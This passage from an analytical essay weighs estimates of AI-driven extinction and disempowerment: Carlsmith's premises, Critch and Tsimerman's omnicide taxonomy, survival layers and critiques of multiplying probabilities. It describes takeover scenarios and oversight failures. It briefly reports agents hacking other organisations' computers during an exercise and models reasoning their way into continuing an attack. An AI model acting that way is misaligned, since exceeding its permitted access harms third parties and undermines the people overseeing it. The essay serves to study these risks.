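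The probability of human extinction is hard to estimate for any cause, not just AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes in *Extinction of the human species* that any cause would require events that either have never happened or have historically been very improbable. Nobody can therefore calculate a rate from past cases the way an insurer can for house fires.

Vermeer is right that a forecast of extinction isn't a measurement, but his own study shows that people can investigate parts of the scenario without being able to test the whole. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) sensibly argues that evidence that AI could contribute to a major cyberattack doesn't establish the probability of extinction. Each step between the two needs its own argument, but researchers can still study mechanisms and test components. For example, RAND's finding about nuclear weapons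 depends on facts such as the number of warheads and the area of the world's farmland, which stay the same however clever the attacker is. The parts of the scenario that depend on what a superintelligence would invent are the hardest to forecast.

### Losing control without dying

The Existential Risk Observatory argues more convincingly that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940, German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, by the group's figures, and the Netherlands, a country of about 9 million people, surrendered. An AI could similarly take control with a show of force and decide later what to do with the survivors.

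This argument matters a lot for the wider question, because an AI that had taken over would already run the physical systems and would no longer have to hide, which covers the second and fourth items on RAND's list. It would also have plenty of time. One reader objected that the argument changes the question, and it is a little unfair as a criticism of RAND, which deliberately considered only extinction.

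The Dutch example also shows that a population can be defeated without being wiped out. Most people survived the occupation, but around three quarters of the country's Jews were killed. Once people had lost control, their fate depended on what those in power wanted, and they had very little say in it. Disempowerment by AI would put all of humanity in that position, and the outcome could be comfortable, miserable or fatal.

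**Gradual disempowerment.** People could also lose control gradually, without being conquered, as Krueger described. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues argue that this could happen through "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", even if no single advance in AI were transformative. In their account, AI would replace workers and increasingly shape culture through the material it generates, while governments would come to rely on AI administrators that were efficient but left citizens little role. The loss of control might be irreversible by the time it was obvious.

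Losing economic and political power would not by itself kill people. If their share of all income fell from 60% to 1% while the economy grew a hundredfold, their total income would still be about 1.7 times what it was before. They could be politically powerless and still live better than they do now. The danger is that machines might bid up the price of land, energy and food faster than human incomes rose, when people no longer had enough power to protect what they needed.

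*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five ways AI could lead to human extinction. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley. Jacob Tsimerman is a Fields medallist at Toronto who has since decided to leave mathematical research for OpenAI, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*. They wrote the paper for people who hear warnings of extinction and ask, "But how?" They sort every possible case by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and tell one story for each category.

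| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Does it need a hostile AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over work and then politics. Farmland goes to solar panels and other machinery, and most people starve. | No |
| States | Countries become self-sufficient and hand their defences to automated drones, whose responses escalate into a world war. | No |
| Institutions | Robotics companies that can supply and defend themselves end up at war with governments. | No |
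| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity gone use AI to prepare an attack. | No |
| AI | AI systems seize power with the support of some people, build an economy that needs nobody, and then kill the survivors. | Yes |

Only one of the five extinction scenarios requires an AI that wants to kill people. Showing that AI systems have no desires of their own, or that they always obey their owners, would therefore address only part of the concern.

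The taxonomy is exhaustive only because anything that kills everyone must be either intended by somebody or not, so it can't show that any of the stories is likely. Some of the details also look premature. In Critch and Tsimerman's stories, household robots do the laundry from 2027, but no model managed to put any laundry in the washing machine in Artificial Analysis' tests in November 2026.

They also use a looser standard than RAND's. They define *omnicide* as the killing of all or almost all humans, so a disaster with 800,000 survivors would count for them but not for Vermeer. Several of their scenarios end when most people are dead. The scenario in which nobody intends the deaths and the one in which AI does come closest to answering Marcus, because in both the machine economy takes over the land and living things on which any survivors would depend. But that economy has to exist first,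 and the last people become dispensable only after robots replace the workers who maintain it.

Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, since nobody would be killed. Such an extinction would be slower, and people would have more time to reverse it.

**Resistance.** Every gradual scenario needs an explanation of why people would let it happen. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that they would. His paper *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both rely on feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the damage, as when people notice what a technology is doing to them, argue over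 what it means, and organise against it.

Jedlička borrows a metaphor from *War and Technology*, in which Alex Roland describes a new technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. He thinks the expectation of superintelligence could itself cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a *social singularity*, before any such system exists. That makes it less believable that people would gradually and smoothly become helpless, but it wouldn't necessarily make the future safer, because he expects serious conflict, and developments could branch or reverse in ways nobody has forecast.

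His objection is most convincing for the early stages. Strikes, boycotts and elections work while companies and governments still need people, but a general strike would not stop an economy that can run and repair itself without them. In Critch and Tsimerman's first story, people protest only after robots make up most of the workforce and electorate, and the machines easily put the protests down.

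## Which assumptions carry the weight

An extinction scenario could fail at several points, for example because people might resist in time, and some of these points matter far more than others. One way to find out which matter most is to give every step a probability, multiply the probabilities, then change them one at a time and see how much the result changes.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. An *existential catastrophe* drastically reduces the value of the futures that humanity could realistically have, so permanent disempowerment can count even if everybody survives. Carlsmith gave each premise in his argument a probability, assuming that the earlier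 premises were true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power over people would help those plans, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use: 40%.
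4. Some of the systems that people deploy do seek power, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

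The premises don't mention recursive self-improvement or require a single AI to dominate the world, so someone who rejects both ideas can still accept the argument. Rapid self-improvement would, however, raise several of the numbers.

Carlsmith warns readers to put very little weight on the figures. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI tend to worry about it. The estimate is too unstable to be much use as a forecast, but the calculation still helps to compare the premises.

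### Changing one premise at a time

Suppose someone concludes from progress since 2021 that the first premise, on timing, is 95% likely. The overall risk rises to 0.051 × 0.95/0.65, or about 7.5%. Even complete certainty about timing would give only 7.9%. Adding Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two still leaves the figure just below 10%, so he must also have become more worried about something other than timing, though he doesn't say what in his note on the revision.

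The third premise concerns the difficulty of alignment. If the timing premise stays at 65%, raising the probability of the third premise from 10% to 90% raises the overall risk ninefold, from about 1.3% to about 11.6%.

Doubling the probability of any premise doubles the result, but a well-informed person could reasonably change some probabilities much more than others. The sixth premise is already at 95%, so raising it makes almost no difference. The third could be much higher or lower, because informed people disagree widely about alignment.

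One optimist, the philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6% in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the steps behind that figure. Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70% chance of preventing catastrophic misalignment and, if that fails, gives better methods a 70% chance of working. The chance that both fail is therefore 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

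Harms replies that no existing AI is aligned, and that today's models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with present methods would very probably have the wrong goals. None of these people estimates the probability of exactly Carlsmith's third premise, but a range of 10% to 90% fairly represents how much they disagree.

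Opinions about timing differ less, at least for 2070. Answers from experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed this spring imply about a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2065, which is a more demanding milestone than Carlsmith's. *AI 2027* predicts very capable systems much sooner. Raising that probability from 60% to 100% would multiply the risk by less than 1.7.

Timing matters much more when the deadline is closer. The same survey implies about a 40% chance by 2050, so the chance by 2036, the end of Hubinger's decade, is lower. If reasonable estimates for 2036 run from 10% to 90%, timing changes the result ninefold, as much as alignment does. The critics who answered Coxon by disputing the pace of progress were therefore raising an important objection to his 2030 date, but their argument would be much less reassuring to someone worried about the next fifty years.

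Carlsmith's argument also depends heavily on his fifth premise, that the damage from power-seeking AI would scale to the disempowerment of humanity. He compares $1 trillion of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of disempowerment.

Changing one premise alone can be misleading, because some of them are connected. Carlsmith gave the third premise 40% partly because he thought fifty years was a long time to make progress on alignment. If the systems arrive within a few years, researchers will lose most of that time. Someone who therefore raises timing to 95% and the difficulty of alignment to 60% gets an overall risk of about 11.3%, compared with 7.5% from raising timing alone.

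### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from the question of how humanity could survive AI and describes four layers of protection, each with its own difficulty.

- **A technical barrier.** Scientists never work out how to make AI extremely powerful. But superintelligence may not be necessary for disaster, since millions of human-level AIs running much of the economy and many weapons could also be dangerous.
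- **A ban.** Humanity forbids the research. An accident might persuade people to agree to this, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but every country and company in a race has a reason to keep going.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI has no goal that requires destroying us. It doesn't need to be a moral saint, and indifference would be enough. But even an indifferent AI could compete with people for energy and materials, or resist their attempts to control it.
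- **Oversight.** People reliably detect dangerous systems and disable them. But every method relies on something that can fail, such as a human operator or an off switch.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the layers to four weighted coins. Humanity tosses the second only if the first lands tails, and so on, and is destroyed only if all four land tails. If the layers fail with probabilities f₁ to f₄, each given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is

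f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄.

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing, the risk of destruction is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is about 66%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is one in 10,000. A ninefold disagreement about each layer's chance of failing therefore becomes a 6,561-fold (9⁴) disagreement about the risk of destruction. The paper mistakenly applies that ratio to the chance of *survival*, which differs only about threefold (34% versus 99.99%).

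People can hold fairly ordinary opinions about each layer and still reach completely different conclusions. The model also shows what optimists must assume. Suppose there is a 20% chance that neither a technical barrier nor a ban stops extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk below 5%, alignment and oversight together must then have more than a 75% chance of saving us.

The paper's pessimism about oversight depends heavily on its time frame of a few thousand years. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have about a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years (0.999^2000), but a 99% chance of lasting ten. Small risks that add up over millennia make it unwise to rely on oversight forever, but they don't make failure likely by 2036.

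The definitions matter too. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if nearly everyone dies, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. They call AI "extremely powerful" if it has the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so the physical difficulty of killing everyone, which Marcus asks about, is part of the first layer. Readers who consider only intelligence when estimating that layer may forget that AI would also need factories, robots and electricity.

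### When multiplying misleads

Yudkowsky thinks that calculations of this kind often make real dangers look negligible, and calls the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave each a 50% chance. After Trump had passed the first four, the same reasoning would have given him a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump's early successes were evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so they should have raised the later probabilities.

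A similar problem could affect estimates of AI risk. Suppose that AI is either hard or easy to control, with equal probability. Three safeguards each fail 80% of the time if it is hard and 20% of the time if it is easy. Before anyone knows which is true, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these figures gives 12.5%. The true chance that all three fail is

(0.8³ + 0.2³)/2 = 26%.

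Once two safeguards have failed, AI is probably hard to control, and the third has about a 76% chance of failing. Someone who kept using 50% would underestimate the danger by half.

Yudkowsky's second complaint is that people overlook alternative routes. According to MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), AI could have several advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough for it to outperform them quickly. If five advantages each had an independent 30% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was enough would be 83%. Someone who thought AI needed all five would put the chance at 0.2%. But real advantages aren't independent. For example, slow experiments in a field would limit the value of both fast thinking and mathematical ability.

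A calculation can also leave out an entire kind of catastrophe. Carlsmith deliberately excludes cases in which people use AI as a weapon. Harms reports that Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse an 8% chance of leading to disaster, about three times his figure for misalignment. By those estimates, leaving out misuse would matter more than most changes to Carlsmith's premises.

Yudkowsky's third complaint is that people avoid assigning very high probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 80% each multiply to 11%. Carlsmith discusses all three problems, and accepts that his product is a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises. His version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%. But he chose those figures to be consistent with the original ones, so the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

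The same mistake can make disaster look too likely. Harms gives the example of someone who assigns humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years, without knowing much about any particular year. That implies a 63% chance of destruction over the century, even though each yearly figure sounds optimistic.

Listing too few ways to survive also overstates the risk. If the four ways each have a 50% chance of failing, adding a fifth with the same chance cuts the risk from about 6% to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that readers could add others, but doubt that this would justify strong optimism.

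Multiplying probabilities can still be valid, since an event that requires several things to happen can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones and had found only one route that was likely to matter. In the same discussion, a commenter recalled that top forecasters on the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, had used the method all the time. A sensible precaution is to estimate the risk in several ways and find out why the answers differ.

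Bates raises a different objection in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, arguing that averages are misleading when people are extremely unsure about each step. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he thinks we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Suppose that each of three steps has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, and nobody knows which. The average risk is 12.5%, but in seven of the eight combinations the risk is no more than about 8%, and in the eighth it is 73%. Bates is right that the average doesn't describe any of these worlds. Still, people deciding on precautions don't know which world they are in, so they should act on the 12.5%. Research could change that figure quickly. If it showed that one of the steps was at 10%, the average risk would drop to 2.5%.

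### Assumptions without a number

Some of the most important assumptions never appear in these calculations. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace looked for gaps in a three-step argument: superhuman AI will have goals, those goals will be bad, and AI with bad goals will take control of the future from humans.

Grace's first objection is that "having goals" can mean very different things. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees, while a system that pursued the same goal much more aggressively might build a mining empire to pay for better heating. She argues that companies may want something closer to the thermostat, because a system that pursues its goal too inventively is hard to use safely.

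In 2022, she could imagine that most economic demand would be for systems such as GPT or DALL-E, which turn one input into one output. Companies have since worked hard to sell agents, and some agents have broken into other organisations' computers to complete an exercise. This gap in the argument has narrowed, but hacking a company for test answers is still far from trying to control the world.

Grace also doubts that AI's values need to match ours exactly. People's values already differ, and a small mismatch with AI might be no worse than those differences. She compares learning values to learning what faces look like. A child who draws a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a model trained on many pictures almost never does. A commenter on her essay replied that values are harder to learn than faces because nobody can observe them directly, and harder to test too. This objection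 is serious because a system with the wrong values might behave well throughout its tests.

Even an AI with bad values might have no reason to seize power. For example, someone trying to win a timed game of chess shouldn't spend that time raising money to invest in getting better at chess. Grace suspects many AI systems will have similarly short-term goals. Taking over the universe would also require extraordinary effort and resources, and she notes that she pursues her own goals without finding it worth attempting. This argument gets weaker as takeover gets easier, and nobody knows how easy it would be for a superintelligence.

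Grace's third group of objections concerns power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, whereas an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of that difference comes from knowledge and cooperation built up over generations. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person would therefore not necessarily outdo a whole civilisation. But companies can run many copies of a model, and Grace herself expects AI to be very good at coordinating and at absorbing what people have written.

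Grace then rewrites the argument with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours, can do far more than any individual and seek power, yet few people expect them to wipe us out. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, report wrongdoing or leave. An AI that could run a business without staff would lack that restraint. Her comparison is therefore reassuring only while AI depends on people.

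She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but sees no way to be confident that disaster is overwhelmingly likely. The gaps she identifies don't show that the probability is small, because she thinks enough of the uncertainties could turn out badly.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds that Yudkowsky and Soares defend three premises at length in their book but rely throughout on two more that they barely defend. Leaving a premise out of an estimate is equivalent to giving it a probability of 100%. If Carlsmith's 5.1% leaves out a premise that is 70% likely, and his other estimates don't already allow for it, the figure should be about 3.6%.

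People notice different things depending on how finely they divide an argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists as a separate precondition that some systems know they are AI and can tell whether they are in training or in use, while Carlsmith doesn't give this its own premise. This ability has since become a practical problem for people who test AI.

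Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched for unstated assumptions more systematically. They narrowed 233 results from two academic databases to 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed the economic, political and material conditions that AI development depends on, such as access to chips and who owns the infrastructure. Most treated AI's growing abilities as a given. One of the few exceptions was a paper by Thorstad, who argued that limited resources and the laws of physics would eventually constrain improvements in AI.

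They also found that probability calculations were very common, and argue that such figures make speculation look objective. "5%" can indeed sound like a measurement, but a written calculation lets critics identify the figure they reject and see how changing it affects the result. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible ones that policymakers must prioritise. That conclusion is also an estimate, and it is harder to test because it isn't broken into parts that critics can check separately.

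Their complaint about missing infrastructure is fair to much of the academic literature but less fair to Carlsmith, who considers whether a power-seeking AI could get computing power, money, automated factories and human labour. He thinks going from seeking power to keeping it is far from trivial. The review also covers only papers indexed in the two databases by September 2024, and Bareis and colleagues note that critics seem to publish elsewhere. More importantly, constraints that researchers have ignored may still be too loose to prevent a catastrophe. To count them as evidence against one, someone would have to show which resource would run out and when.

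### Where dependence on people fits

People contribute to AI in several ways, and each affects a different part of the argument.

| What people still provide | What it mainly affects | What it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment in AI research | When very powerful AI arrives and how quickly it improves | What that AI will pursue |
| Goals and instructions | Whether AI starts projects of its own | Whether it pursues a goal as people meant it, or whether the people mean well |
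| Checks, permissions and off switches | Whether misaligned AI can do great damage or take over | Whether the same controls will work on stronger systems |
| Electricity, chips and repairs | Whether AI could kill everyone and keep running | Whether people would still be in control |

If AI continues to need human judgment to improve, Carlsmith's first premise becomes less likely. Lowering its probability from 65% to 30% would cut his overall risk estimate from 5.1% to about 2.4%. The effect on risk by 2036 could be much larger, because a ten-year delay would barely change a forecast for 2070 but could rule out a catastrophe within the decade.

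Slower progress would also give people more chances to correct mistakes. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will cause increasingly serious but contained harm, and that companies will respond by recalling products and governments by passing new laws. If AI takes over its own development, there might be too little time for this. AI's dependence on people in research therefore affects the fifth premise as well as the first. But this dependence can shrink without disappearing, as it has at Anthropic, where research has sped up but still needs people.

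Carlsmith's premises don't require anyone to die. Estimating the risk of extinction means replacing his sixth premise with a stricter one, that everyone dies after humanity loses power. If that is 50% likely, the overall risk is about 2.7%. If it is 10% likely, because AI would need people to maintain its power stations and factories, the risk falls to about 0.5%.

This assumption could therefore matter a great deal for extinction, which RAND's researchers also found very hard to bring about. It matters less for disempowerment, and its importance would fall as robots took over the maintenance.

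**Alignment.** Neither kind of dependence directly affects whether alignment succeeds, because dependence is about what a system can do without people and alignment is about what it would try to do. The agent that learned to run to the coin's old position relied on people for everything and still learned the wrong goal. Even if Marcus is completely right about how much help Claude needed with the Riemann hypothesis, Carlsmith's third premise could be just as likely as before.

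"Needs oversight" can also mean that a system may do harm unless somebody watches it, and this meaning does bear on alignment. Anthropic's finding that its models had reasoned their way into continuing an attack is evidence that alignment is difficult, though it comes from only a narrow set of tasks.

The claim that AI still needs human oversight can therefore raise or lower a risk estimate. Suppose someone lowers Carlsmith's first premise to 50% because AI fails at long projects, but raises the third to 60% because it misbehaves. Their overall risk estimate would be about 5.9%, slightly higher than before, even though they had accepted much of what the critics say about AI's limits.

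Dependence could still help alignment indirectly by giving researchers more time, if Barnett and colleagues are right about how much people can learn from weaker systems.
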